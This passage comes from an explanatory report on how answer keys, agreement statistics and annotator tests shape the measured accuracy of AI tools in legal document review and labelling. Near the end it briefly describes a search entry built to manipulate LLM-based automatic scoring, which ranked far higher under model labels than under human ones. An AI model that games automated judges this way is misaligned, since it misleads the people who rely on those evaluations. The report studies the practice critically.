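The lawyers had read and rejected most of the relevant documents that this review missed. Cormack and Grossman put the older software's recall at 97.2 percent, so it gave the lawyers about 71 of the 73 relevant documents. The lawyers marked 47 of these as relevant and rejected the other 24. Across the archive, that would be about 1,100 relevant documents read and rejected, compared with about 90 that nobody read.

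Cameron also points out that the software treated each wrongly rejected document as an example of an irrelevant one, so the lawyers' mistakes became part of its training. That may have made the ranking less efficient, and the lawyers did read three quarters of the archive. But the unread quarter contained few relevant documents, so the feedback can't explain much of the lost recall.

The lawyers recognised about 66 percent of the relevant documents they read, compared with 95 percent in the legal project that Keeling and colleagues described in 2021. The opioid rule may have been harder to apply, or the lawyers may have interpreted it differently from the expert. Cameron reports that the researchers attribute the 64 percent to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general, so it would be a poor human baseline for another team or case.

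Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing a finished review with one random sample of all the documents, not just the unread ones. The expert's sample included documents that the lawyers had read and rejected, so it could reveal errors that the team's check could not.

### A second look at 151 documents

After labelling the sample, the expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant but aiR had flagged. This time he could see aiR's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten of the documents to relevant and, according to Cameron, moved another six to "borderline".

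If the ten changes were right, the sample contained at least 83 relevant documents. The expert had originally found 73 of them, so his recall was at most 88 percent. aiR had found 74, or 89 percent. The 88 percent reported for aiR therefore comes from the original blind labels, which are the better basis for the comparison.

On the revised labels, aiR has slightly higher recall than the expert who supplied the original labels. The second review was a one-sided form of the discrepant analysis described earlier, so each change gave aiR another correct answer and the expert another miss. The expert had initially found nine more relevant documents than aiR, so ten changes were enough to give aiR the higher recall.

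Cameron objects that nobody tested whether the expert could have changed his mind about any documents he had marked as relevant after reading aiR's reasoning. Rechecking the nine that aiR had missed could only have raised its recall, since each one he dropped would have meant one fewer miss. Its recall could have fallen only if he had rechecked documents on which he and aiR agreed, especially the roughly 776 that neither had marked as relevant.

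Suppose 1 percent of those 776 documents, or about eight, were relevant. With the ten changed labels, the sample would then contain 91 relevant documents, and aiR's recall would fall to 81 percent. The team's recall would be between 52 and 71 percent, depending on how many of the 18 added documents it had flagged. aiR would still lead by 10 to 30 points.

Reversing the ranking would take many more errors. Even if the team had flagged all ten documents that the expert later changed, it would also need to have found 18 relevant documents that both aiR and the expert missed. Those 18 would have to be among the team's other apparent false alarms, of which there were at most 63. When the expert rechecked aiR's disputed documents, about one in 15 turned out to be relevant, and at that rate the 63 would include only about four. This is an extrapolation, because nobody rechecked the team's disputed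 documents, but it suggests that aiR's lead is more certain than its exact recall.

### Did aiR correct the expert or persuade him?

Keeling presents the ten changes as cases where aiR helped the expert find relevant documents he had missed. He points out that the expert kept his original decision in most cases and so wasn't simply deferring to the software.

Cameron thinks aiR may have persuaded the expert without being right. No second expert reviewed the changes, so the study can't show whether aiR's reasoning was good or only convincing. He is especially concerned that the authors recommend showing aiR's explanations to the people who check its work. Those people may be prone to scrutinising a machine's output too little (automation bias), and well-written explanations could make this worse.

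The expert left 135 of the 151 labels unchanged, which is good evidence against wholesale deference but little evidence that the ten changes were correct. Cameron goes too far, though, when he writes that the study "caught" automation bias happening. If nobody can tell whether the expert was corrected or persuaded, the changes aren't evidence of bias either. Some may have had nothing to do with aiR's reasons, since people sometimes change their minds when they reread a difficult document on their own. The expert didn't reread any documents without seeing the reasons, so the study can't show how often that would have happened.

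Cameron proposes an experiment in which experts see the software's reasoning on both kinds of disagreement and an independent expert judges the changes. The result would matter to firms that test aiR on their own documents. Relativity's software shows aiR's predictions to the people who label the validation sample unless the firm turns this setting off. Redgrave's expert, by contrast, was blind at first. If the predictions influence a firm's reviewers, aiR's measured recall will probably be too high.

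### A second Redgrave test, with no human recall figure

Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave also tested aiR on documents from a company's response to a regulator's subpoena. On 1,600 documents, mostly e-mails and their attachments, aiR achieved 83.9 percent recall and 84.7 percent precision (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*). The researchers believed aiR was then running on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed.

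Two lawyers who had led the original review produced the answer key. They divided the 1,600 documents between them and relabelled them all, with instructions not to defer to aiR's predictions or the earlier decisions. They reread even the documents on which aiR and the original reviewers had agreed, which avoided the one-sided checking in the opioid study's second look. But only one lawyer labelled each document, and telling them not to defer is a weaker safeguard than hiding the earlier answers.

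The same two lawyers had also influenced aiR's instructions. While developing the prompt, the researchers ran it on two batches of 50 documents, asked these lawyers to settle the disagreements between aiR and the original reviewers, and revised the prompt based on the lawyers' explanations. The instructions used in the main test therefore reflected some of the views of the people who would make the answer key, which could have raised aiR's score.

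Keeling, Mangum and colleagues write that aiR identified relevant documents about as well as the attorneys, but they report recall only for aiR. They compare it with the 70 to 75 percent that lawyers commonly accept from older software. The study shows that aiR met that standard, but it provides little evidence about whether aiR found more than the original reviewers had.

The result also depended on aiR's cutoff for flagging a document. aiR graded 368 documents as borderline, and 69 of them were relevant. Counting all the borderline documents as flagged would raise recall to 96.2 percent and lower precision to 58.4 percent. An excerpt released before publication gave a recall of 89 percent, five points above the figure in the final article.

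Precision was much higher than in the opioid study, partly because relevant documents made up 35 percent of this sample but only 7 percent of the opioid sample. With the same recall and specificity, aiR's precision at the lower prevalence would have been about 45 percent instead of 84.7 percent. The remaining difference from the opioid study's 29 percent could reflect a harder legal question, a more lenient setting or both.

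aiR did less well when relevance depended on something outside a document's text. One category covered only documents from 2023, but the tool couldn't use their recorded dates. It found all 17 relevant documents and wrongly flagged 76 others. For another category, the article gives recall as 64 percent and precision as 88 percent. Its own counts of 64 correct flags, 36 false alarms and 8 misses give nearly the reverse, with recall of 89 percent and precision of 64 percent. Here the two lawyers had rechecked only the documents on which aiR and the original reviewers disagreed, so these recall figures may flatter aiR.

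### A low human figure from 2024

An earlier study, *Beyond the Bar* (2024), found an even larger gap between people and a model. Omrani, Yang and colleagues, who worked at Relativity and Redgrave Data, tested a prototype using GPT-4 during a live lawsuit. It had 96 percent recall and 60 percent precision, while the contract lawyers who did the first review had 55 percent recall and 91 percent precision. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 study, still cite the lawyers' result as evidence that human reviewers can miss about half of the relevant documents.

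The contract lawyers' low recall depends heavily on a small number of judgments that weren't blind. Senior attorneys on the case labelled a sample of 547 documents for the answer key, and they could see both the contract lawyers' decisions and GPT-4's output. Of the 90 documents in the sample that the contract lawyers had rejected and GPT-4 had flagged, the senior attorneys marked 38 as relevant.

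Those 38 documents were sampled from a much larger collection and represented about 23,000 others, more than two fifths of the estimated total of relevant documents. Nobody tested whether GPT-4's output had wrongly persuaded the senior attorneys, but if it had in half of the 38 cases, the contract lawyers' true recall would have been about 70 percent instead of 55.

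## Tests with several annotators: agreement and replacement

The legal comparison treated one expert's labels as correct. When no such expert is available, researchers often have several people label the same items and check how closely the model agrees with them. This also shows how much the annotators disagree with one another, so researchers can test whether the model agrees with them about as closely as they agree among themselves. The result depends on how agreement is measured, and a model can pass this test either because it is accurate or because it shares the annotators' mistakes.

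### High agreement on a rare class

Percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way, can be high even when they find mostly different documents. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 1,000 documents. Ana flags 30 as relevant and Ben flags 20, but they both flag only 10 of the same documents. They disagree on 30 documents, so their agreement is 97 percent. An annotator who flagged nothing would also agree with Ana on 97 percent of the documents.

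Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance applied earlier to the two Verizon teams, works like this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement the annotators would reach if they flagged documents at random, each at their usual rate. Ana flags 3 percent of the documents and Ben 2 percent. By chance, they would both flag 0.06 percent of the collection and both leave 95.06 percent unflagged, so Pₑ is 95.12 percent. Since Pₒ is 97 percent, kappa is (97 − 95.12) / (100 − 95.12), or 0.39. Kappa is 0 for the annotator who flags nothing.

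The table compares this collection with one in which about half of the documents are relevant. Ana and Ben disagree on 30 documents in each collection.

| | Rare class | Balanced class |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 485 |
| Only Ana flags | 20 | 20 |
| Only Ben flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 960 | 485 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
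| Ben's recall against Ana's labels | 33% | 96% |
| Ana's recall against Ben's labels | 50% | 98% |

Some researchers call it a paradox when kappa is low despite high agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes Gwet's AC1 as a response to this paradox. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label is much more common than the other. But in a search for rare documents, the low kappa is the more useful warning. AC1 is higher in the first column, where Ben found only a third of Ana's documents, than in the second. It would also be 0.97 for Ana and the annotator who flags nothing.

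Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skip items. James treats alpha and kappa as equivalent for two annotators who label everything, which is nearly right. Kappa uses each annotator's own flagging rate, while alpha pools the two, so alpha is lower when those rates differ. If Ana flagged 300 documents and Ben flagged 100 of those and no others, kappa would be 0.41 and alpha 0.38.

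### One annotator's recall is the other's precision

If Ana's labels are the answer key, Ben's recall is 10 out of 30. If Ben's labels are the key, Ana's precision is 10 out of 30. One annotator's recall therefore becomes the other's precision when the key is switched.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the same whichever annotator supplies the key. Ana and Ben both flagged 10 documents and made 50 flags in total, so their F1 is 2 × 10 / 50, or 0.40. George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild showed in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (2005) that the average F1 across pairs of experts equals their average agreement on positive items, and that kappa approaches this figure as the number of items nobody flagged grows. Kappa for Ana and Ben is 0.39. Pairwise F1 is especially useful when nobody can count the negatives, as when annotators mark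 phrases in a text.

The two teams that reread the Verizon documents had recall of 40 and 48 percent against each other's labels, which gives an F1 of 44 percent. The F1 measures how similar their selections were, but it can't show which team was better, because it would be the same if the teams swapped labels.

High agreement doesn't show that the annotators are right. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce it, and that tight deadlines may raise it by encouraging superficial judgments. Suppose the instructions for the price-fixing investigation told annotators to flag every document containing the word "price". They would agree almost perfectly, and all of them would miss the message about lunch with a competitor. Low agreement isn't always the annotators' fault, since some documents are ambiguous.

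### How a model can beat every individual

Suppose five annotators each label 80 percent of documents correctly and make their errors independently. Their majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are right, which happens 94 percent of the time.

A model could reach the same accuracy by learning from many people's labels, because their random mistakes would tend to cancel out. If researchers then scored it against the majority vote of five other annotators, the model and the majority would both be right on 88.8 percent of the documents and both wrong on 0.3 percent, so they would agree on 89 percent. A single person would agree with that majority on only 77 percent. The model's higher score would be justified, because it would make fewer mistakes than any individual annotator.

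A model can therefore agree with a human annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. Two of these annotators would agree on only 68 percent of documents, but the model would agree with either of them on 77 percent. The same reasoning applies to Voorhees's 65 percent bound, which was for matching one person's labels.

The comparison changes if the annotators all make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 documents use code words that none of the annotators understand, so they all mislabel them. Each annotator labels 89 percent of the remaining documents correctly, which keeps their overall accuracy at 80 percent. The model doesn't understand the code words either, but on the other documents it is as accurate as a five-person majority. The table also includes one annotator who knows the code words and is otherwise no better than the rest.

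| | True accuracy | Agreement with a majority of five other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Typical annotator | 80% | 89% |
| Model that doesn't know the code | 89% | 98% |
| Annotator who knows the code | 90% | 79% |

The model again beats the typical annotator, but the most accurate of the three annotators now has the lowest score. If the coded documents are relevant, the majority vote leaves all of them off the answer key, so missing them doesn't lower the model's apparent recall. As explained earlier, adding annotators who miss the same documents wouldn't correct this, and neither would a latent class model.

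### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns the question of whether a model can replace an annotator into a series of contests with individual people. For classification, it works like this:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items. The test's creators found that 50 to 100 randomly chosen items are usually enough.
2. Researchers leave one person out. On each item, they score the model by the share of the remaining people whose label it matches, and they score the person left out in the same way.
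3. They calculate the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. They subtract a cost margin from the person's share and use a t-test to check whether the model's share is larger than what remains. If it is, the model wins against that person.
5. They repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

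Suppose the model and two of three annotators mark a document as relevant, and the third annotator marks it as irrelevant. When the test leaves out the third annotator, the model matches both of the others and the third annotator matches neither, so the model does better on this document. When the test leaves out either of the other two, that person and the model each match one of the remaining annotators, so they tie.

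The third annotator does worse than the model here even if the document really is irrelevant. The paper that introduced the test proves that a model can't do better than to give the majority label on every item, because it then never scores below the person left out. The test uses the group's labels as an approximation of the truth, so a model that reproduced all the group's collective mistakes would get a perfect score.

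Because of the cost margin, a model can pass the test even if it does somewhat worse than the people it would replace. The suggested margins are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, because a model saves more money when it replaces someone expensive. Suppose an expert does better than the model on 20 percent of documents, the model does better on 5 percent, and they tie on the rest. The expert leads by 15 percentage points, which is within the 20-point margin. With 500 documents, the test would probably count this as a win for the model.

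That may be a sensible basis for saving money, but it doesn't show that the model outperforms the expert. To claim that, the test's creators say, researchers should set the margin to zero and use known correct answers where they exist. When the creators varied the margin for four models from 2024, all of them failed on nearly every dataset with a margin below 0.05, and nearly all passed with a margin above 0.3.

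Counting wins avoids the problem with averages shown in the example of the three retina specialists. With a margin of zero, a model that beat the specialists' average but outperformed only one of them would have a winning rate of at most one third.

The choice of annotators still matters, because weak annotators are easier to beat. The test's creators therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and to use a smaller margin when agreement was low. They also offer a version for projects with only one expert, which compares how well the model and non-experts match the expert's labels. Like the Redgrave study, this version can make a model look better than it is if the non-experts are poor annotators.

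### When nearly every label is the same

A model can pass the basic test by always choosing the most common label. In one dataset, annotators rated the consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, and the majority score was 5 for 89 percent of them. A model that always answered 5 would tie on at least that many summaries and pass. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly 5s. On average, it did at least as well as the left-out annotator on 87 percent of items, compared with about 45 percent for the other models. Yet across the whole dataset, its ratings correlated at only 0.12 with people's.

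Document review has the same problem when relevant documents are rare. Suppose three experts all mark the same 7 of 100 documents as relevant, and a model flags none. The model ties with each expert on 93 documents and loses on 7. Its net loss of 7 points is well within the 20-point margin, so it passes with zero recall.

The test's creators also adapted it to weight each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. In the example, the 7 relevant documents together then count as much as the 93 irrelevant ones. The model's net loss rises from 7 to 50 points, and the model fails the test.

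The correction makes the result depend heavily on seven documents. The weighted sample carries about as much information as 26 equally weighted documents, according to the test's formula. Researchers who want to test a model on a rare class therefore need to label far more documents or choose a sample with extra relevant ones. Even with the weighting, the majority of annotators still determines which documents count as relevant.

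### AltRA-Test and mixed panels

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many of the same items, and large projects often can't arrange this. AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, needs only several human labels for each item, and it doesn't matter who gave them:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, as large as the original set.
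2. For each item, they draw three of its human labels to form an all-human panel.
3. They form a mixed panel by replacing one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the model's.
4. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. They repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in more than 95 percent of the repeats, replacing a person lowers alpha by less than a set margin.

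This is a non-inferiority test, so the model must not be much worse than a person. The standard margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha. If people's alpha is 0.9, the mixed panels' alpha can be up to 0.01 lower, and if it is 0.2, theirs can be up to 0.08 lower. The test therefore allows a larger drop on subjective tasks, where people agree less.

Because alpha corrects for chance, the test also rejects the model that flags nothing. When the three experts agree perfectly on the 7 relevant documents, replacing one of them with that model lowers alpha from 1 to 0.48, which exceeds the allowed margin of zero.

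Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the right answers. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98 percent of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators passed the test, as did fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate models. With only two labels, such as relevant and irrelevant, 82 percent of the more accurate models passed, so researchers would need more items for the same reliability.

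They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models could not handle every type of data, so there were 201 pairs of model and dataset. With a standard prompt that asked the model to reason before answering, 71 pairs (35 percent) passed. When each model used its best prompting technique for each dataset, 95 pairs (47 percent) passed. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it counts only the best of up to five attempts.

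Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the prompt, so a pass on one task is poor evidence for another. Every model passed when rating restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer seemed. Human annotators agreed very well on loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with even the best model reduced alpha to 0.61. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, the most of any model.

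In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model on the panel than without it. In 12 others, it was lower by an acceptably small amount.

One dataset came with independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test reflected accuracy. The task was to name the object in a small photograph, and people were right 94 percent of the time on average. The researchers tested 45 combinations of a model and a prompt. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that passing can reflect accuracy, but people seldom get this task wrong, so it provides little evidence about tasks on which people tend to make the same mistakes.

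### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass AltRA-Test and have higher recall than a typical annotator while missing a whole class of important documents. Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 700 are relevant and 50 of those are critical. If annotators find all 50 but overlook many of the routine ones, a model that misses all 50 can still have higher recall by finding more of the routine ones.

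| | Typical annotator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine relevant documents found, of 650 | 520 | 585 |
| Critical items found, of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Irrelevant documents flagged, of 9,300 | 186 | 186 |
| Recall | 81.4% | 83.6% |

If the errors on the other documents are independent, alpha is 0.590 for three people and 0.588 when the model replaces one of them. The margin would allow alpha to fall to 0.549, so the model would almost certainly pass if the whole collection were labelled. Its more consistent labels on routine documents make up for missing every critical item. The people had found the critical items, so comparing their labels with the model's would reveal the misses, but a single agreement figure averages them with the results on routine documents.

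The same averaging can hide the views of a minority. One of the datasets contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by 123 people, whom Omar and colleagues divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels came from all the raters, but only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed within each of the 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. These failures were narrow, and running 13 tests makes it more likely that a model will fail at least one by chance, so the results justify a closer look but don't prove bias.

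A label chosen by a minority of annotators can matter even when that minority isn't a demographic group. If only one annotator in five recognises a veiled threat, the majority label is "no threat", and a model that agrees with the majority is scored as correct. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests giving extra weight to items that a single annotator flagged, or to annotators who are more sensitive to the problem. This requires researchers to decide in advance whose judgment deserves more weight, because they can't determine that from the labels.

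Neither test can detect shared errors, and these can help a model pass. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who tended to pick the same wrong answer. Models that were more accurate than the annotators passed every time if they shared this tendency, but 91 percent of the time if they didn't.

Very low human agreement widens AltRA-Test's margin so much that a model answering at random can pass. In simulations, such a model passed in 62 to 92 percent of runs when the human annotators' alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Even then, a single alpha covers both easy and disputed items, and a model can perform differently on the two, as a later section shows.

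### Stating a model's worth as a number of people

*Survey Equivalence* (2021), by Paul Resnick and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how much human work a model could replace, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't show. The method scores the model against one person at a time, then scores the combined labels of one, two, three or more other people against that same person. The model's survey equivalence, which they later called rater equivalence, is the smallest number of people whose combined labels score as well as the model does.

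With annotators who are right 80 percent of the time and make independent errors, the figures would be as follows.

| Labels compared with one more annotator | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 68% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 74% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 77% |
| Majority of seven | 97% | 78% |
| Perfect labels | 100% | 80% |

A model that agreed with individual annotators 77 percent of the time would be equivalent to five people. That is close to the maximum, because individual annotators make mistakes and even perfect labels would agree with them only 80 percent of the time. Expressing performance as a number of people also makes it easier to compare a model with a process that uses two screeners instead of one.

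The method works with different scoring measures, but percent agreement would be a poor choice for rare documents, as Ana and Ben's labels illustrate. The method also measures worth only against the annotators' labels. In the code-word example, two typical annotators would agree on 82 percent of the documents, but the annotator who knew the code would agree with a typical annotator on only 72 percent, so by this measure the most accurate person would be worth less than one rater.

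### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI agents work through scientific problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the agents' records, labelling passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence and other kinds of reasoning step. In a check on 25 records, two human annotators agreed with each other 92.6 percent of the time, and the model agreed with the humans 95.7 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that the model performed within the range of human experts.

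If every label were a yes-or-no decision and all errors were independent, these figures would mean that the people were right about 96 percent of the time and the model more than 99 percent. Another possible explanation is that the model's labels follow one person's conventions, because before the check an expert repeatedly revised the prompts and label definitions until the model's annotations matched the expert's own reading of the records. If the people in the check shared those conventions but sometimes applied them carelessly, the model's labels would closely match theirs whether or not the conventions were sound.

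Ríos-García and colleagues also report a version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence, with an average of 0.853 between the human annotators. For yes-or-no labels, this coefficient is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 92.6 percent agreement. If some kinds of step were rare, the annotators could have disagreed about most instances of them and still had a high score. Pairwise F1 for each kind of step would show whether they did.

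OpenAI found the opposite pattern with GDPval (2025), a benchmark in which experts compare AI models' work with that of professionals. Its automated grader agreed with the experts about 66 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another about 71 percent of the time. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the experts would be right about 82 percent of the time and the grader about 75 percent, a larger gap than the five points in agreement. OpenAI judged the grader less reliable than experts and did not replace them with it.

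## Experiments that change the answer key

Agreement figures measure how similar two sets of labels are, but not how much a model's score depends on who made the answer key. Researchers can measure that dependence by keeping the items and the model's answers the same, or nearly the same, and scoring those answers against a second set of labels.

### When annotators see the model's suggestions

Many projects save money by having a model suggest labels and people review them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when such labels become the answer key. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five crowd workers labelled each excerpt with any of 20 themes, and a theme was added to the answer key if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw themes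 that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had suggested.

GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama had 0.44 when scored against the unaided group's labels. Both scores rose to 0.79 when each model was scored against the labels of people who had seen that model's suggestions, even though the excerpts and the models' answers were the same. On a theme about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

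Schroeder and colleagues explain the rise by anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see. On average, 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 suggested had majority support among workers who didn't see the suggestions. Among workers who did see them, 81 to 87 percent had majority support, whether or not the screen said that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions didn't save time, although some of the extra time may have been what workers took to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

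Anchoring can raise apparent recall in two ways. People may accept suggestions they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and they may search less carefully for what the model missed. Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 relevant documents. Annotators working alone find 70 percent of the documents the model found and 70 percent of those it missed. Their answer key has 42 documents the model found and 28 it missed, so the model's apparent recall is 60 percent, which is correct. Annotators who see the model's output accept 57 of the 60 documents it found but notice only 14 of the 40 it missed. Their key has 71 documents, and the model's apparent recall is about 80 percent. The second key is slightly more complete and has no wrong labels, but it gives a much worse estimate of recall.

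The suggestions may also have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. The experiment can't show which count is better, because the themes are a matter of interpretation and nobody had an independent answer. It is similarly unclear whether the expert who changed ten labels after reading aiR's reasons improved them. The experiment shows that the score depends heavily on how people made the key, but not that 0.47 was the right score. Specialists might also be less influenced by suggestions than crowd workers are.

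In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with objectively right answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted errors among them. Reviewers caught 82 percent of the misspelled figures and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31 percent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, and people who viewed AI more favourably let more errors through.

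No group worked without suggestions, so the low figure may reflect difficult rules more than anchoring. The figure still matters for an answer key because reviewers seem to correct a model's isolated errors more reliably than those it makes by consistently misapplying a rule. A model that misapplies a rule when suggesting labels will probably misapply it again when tested.

### The same X-ray readings under two keys

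A new answer key can change human scores too. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, studied images rather than text. Fifty-one high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI tool, at least four weeks apart. The researchers scored the decisions first against the labels in a public archive, then against those of one radiologist and two trainees, who had graded the images without seeing the archive's labels or the tool's output.

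| | Archive labels, 50 images | Panel labels, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Recall without AI | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| Recall with AI | 72.4% | 80.7% |
| Specificity without AI | 53.6% | 72.9% |
| Specificity with AI | 58.2% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy of calling every knee arthritic | 50.0% | 77.8% |

The students' accuracy without AI rose by 18 points even though they had made no new decisions. The tool's apparent benefit shrank from 4.9 to 2.4 points of accuracy, and from 5.2 to 0.8 points of recall. In the main analysis, chance could explain the smaller gain in accuracy.

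The two columns cover different images, however, because the main analysis left out the 23 of 50 that the panel graded as doubtful. Of the remaining 27 images, 21 showed arthritis, so calling every knee arthritic would score 77.8 percent. This imbalance doesn't inflate balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. The tool raised balanced accuracy by 4.6 points under the panel's labels, almost as much as under the archive's. That gain comes mostly from the six healthy knees, so it is weak evidence that the tool helped, but still a good reason not to conclude that the benefit disappeared.

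The benefit shrank in the main analysis mostly because that analysis left out the doubtful images. On the remaining 27, the benefit was small and could be due to chance even with the archive's own labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore kept all 50 images and changed only the labels. The benefit almost vanished when they counted the doubtful knees as healthy. When they counted them as arthritic, it was smaller than the original estimate and no longer statistically significant.

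The tool had been trained on other images with the archive's labels, so on the doubtful X-rays the students may have learned the archive's conventions from it more than how to recognise arthritis. The panel's labels weren't necessarily closer to the truth, since its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the full five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18). Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions differed depending on which of two expert answer keys they used.

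The percentages do not apply to document review, but both problems can arise there. Leaving out borderline documents can raise a human baseline even if the annotators perform no better. A model whose instructions reflect the habits of the people who wrote the answer key may also gain most of its lead on those documents. Scoring them first as relevant and then as irrelevant would show how much of the lead depends on them.

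### Keys made by a model

Researchers can also let a language model make the whole answer key. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates hospitals that use a language model to extract labels from radiology reports, then use those labels to test software that reads the scans. The simulation used 10,000 artificial cases at each of four prevalences and varied the labelling model's recall and specificity between 90 and 100 percent.

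At 10 percent prevalence, labels with 90 percent specificity made a perfect system appear to have about 53 percent recall. The study's abstract gives this result for labels with 95 percent specificity, but the formula for apparent recall then gives 69 percent. At 30 percent prevalence, a perfect system's apparent recall never fell below 79 percent. At 90 percent prevalence, label errors instead lowered a perfect system's apparent specificity, which could fall to about 53 percent if the labelling model missed a tenth of the positive cases.

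For rare classes, Chavoshi and colleagues recommend prompts that give the labelling model high specificity. A lenient prompt that works well for screening abstracts could therefore produce a poor answer key.

The simulations assumed that the labelling model and the system being tested made independent errors. Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated the range of possible scores without that assumption. In one example, prevalence is 30 percent, the labels have 90 percent recall and specificity, and the tested system has 80 percent of each. The system's apparent recall would be 68 percent if the errors were independent, but it could range from 62 to 91 percent depending on how they overlap. They give the upper limit as 81.6 percent, apparently because they divided by the number of cases the system flagged instead of the number the labels marked positive.

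When a language model is scored against another model's labels, errors the two share may well raise its score. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels. The models may have been right where the workers were wrong, but using GPT-4's labels as the answer key would have given Llama a higher score either way.

Model-made labels can still be good enough for ranking search systems. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's assessors at TREC. On the 27 topics that the assessors labelled without help, they judged an average of 157 passages per topic to be at least related to the query, while GPT-4o judged 225. Yet 77 sets of search results ranked in much the same order whether they were scored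 with the model's labels or the assessors', including when the measure was recall.

That reassurance depends on the systems having no special connection to the labelling model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes an entry built to show that automatic scoring could be manipulated. It ranked 5th under automatic labels and 28th under human ones. Comparing people with a language model is closer to this case than to an ordinary ranking, because the language model is more likely than the people to share the labelling model's errors.

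### Why labels change on a second look

*Core open science practices in major medical journals* (Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama models could detect practices such as data sharing in 303 medical articles. Trained students had independently labelled every article twice, and Vinatier had settled their disagreements. After the models ran, Vinatier rechecked some of the labels and corrected 21 of 66 for data sharing, 10 of 60 for the use of a reporting guideline and 10 of 55 for registering the study in advance.

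About a third of the checked data-sharing labels were wrong, but this isn't the error rate for the whole key, because the recheck focused on articles where a model had answered "no" or disagreed with the human label. The 21 corrections amount to 7 percent of all 303 articles, and nobody knows how many errors remain. The check also wasn't independent, because Vinatier had settled the original labels and helped write the prompts.

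Vinatier and colleagues say the data-sharing corrections mostly reflected disagreement about definitions rather than oversights. The study counted any stated intention to share data, even if only on request, and a reader could reasonably have used a different definition. It helps to separate three causes of unreliable labels, because a second reading affects each differently.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Likely result of a careful second reading |
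|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The annotator misses something the text makes clear | The annotator corrects the label |
| Ambiguity | The text supports more than one label | Careful people still disagree |
| Unclear rules | The text is clear, but the instructions don't settle whether it counts | People agree once someone settles the rule |

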